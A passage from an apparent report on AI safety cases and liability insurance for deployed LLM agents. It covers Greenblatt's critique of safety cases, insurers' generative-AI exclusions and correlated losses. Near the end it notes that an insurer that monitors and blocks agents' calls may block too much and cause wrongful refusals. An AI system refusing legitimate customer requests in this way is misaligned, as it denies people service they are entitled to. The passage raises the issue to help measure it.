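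In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases for AI have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort people's judgment, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The paper replies that this criticism applies to a document written at the end to confirm a decision. A case that developers start early and revise as they find hazards can help direct the testing.

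The reply is persuasive only if the case can change a decision. The RobotCorp case is encouraging because it was written to inform a decision on whether to fund more work. It set out which controls and evidence the agent would still need, rather than arguing that the agent was already safe. The DeepMind review also supports the reply in part, because outsiders had an explicit argument to challenge and found several unresolved doubts. Test results alone might have had the same gaps but would have been harder to fault.

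Greenblatt's worry remains reasonable for a bank that has already announced its launch date. An examiner can check whether the safety case influenced the release by asking for its earlier drafts. If doubts never led to a new test, a tighter limit or a delay, the case probably had no influence.

### What insurers add

An auditor usually gets paid whether or not the agent later fails, but an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to ask for good evidence and to charge less for safer agents. For now, though, many are looking for ways to avoid the risk.

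Ordinary insurance policies used to cover AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that one of them removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The definition includes any trained model that can create text, so it would include most LLM agents. If a shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that a lamp is safe in the bathroom and she gets a shock, the shop's general liability policy might no longer pay. A missed card dispute is a financial loss, which normally falls under professional liability cover.

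Lyons points out that one AI error can produce thousands of identical claims, and that insurers have little loss history to help them set a price. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance a year of a $50,000 claim (invented figures). If the shops fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If they all use the same model and fail together, it will usually pay nothing, but in one year out of 100 it will owe $50 million.

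Insurance specialists disagree about AI exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that policies that don't mention AI could leave claims in dispute. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company aims to supply the evidence insurers need to price AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the problem.

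The start-up Harbor wants to monitor a company's agents, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such an insurer would see far more than an annual auditor does. But it might block too much, because it would pay for wrongful refunds and probably not for wrongful refusals. This gives the deployer another reason to count refusals separately.

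Before release, the deployer should ask its insurer in writing which policy would pay if the agent gave a customer a harmful wrong answer.
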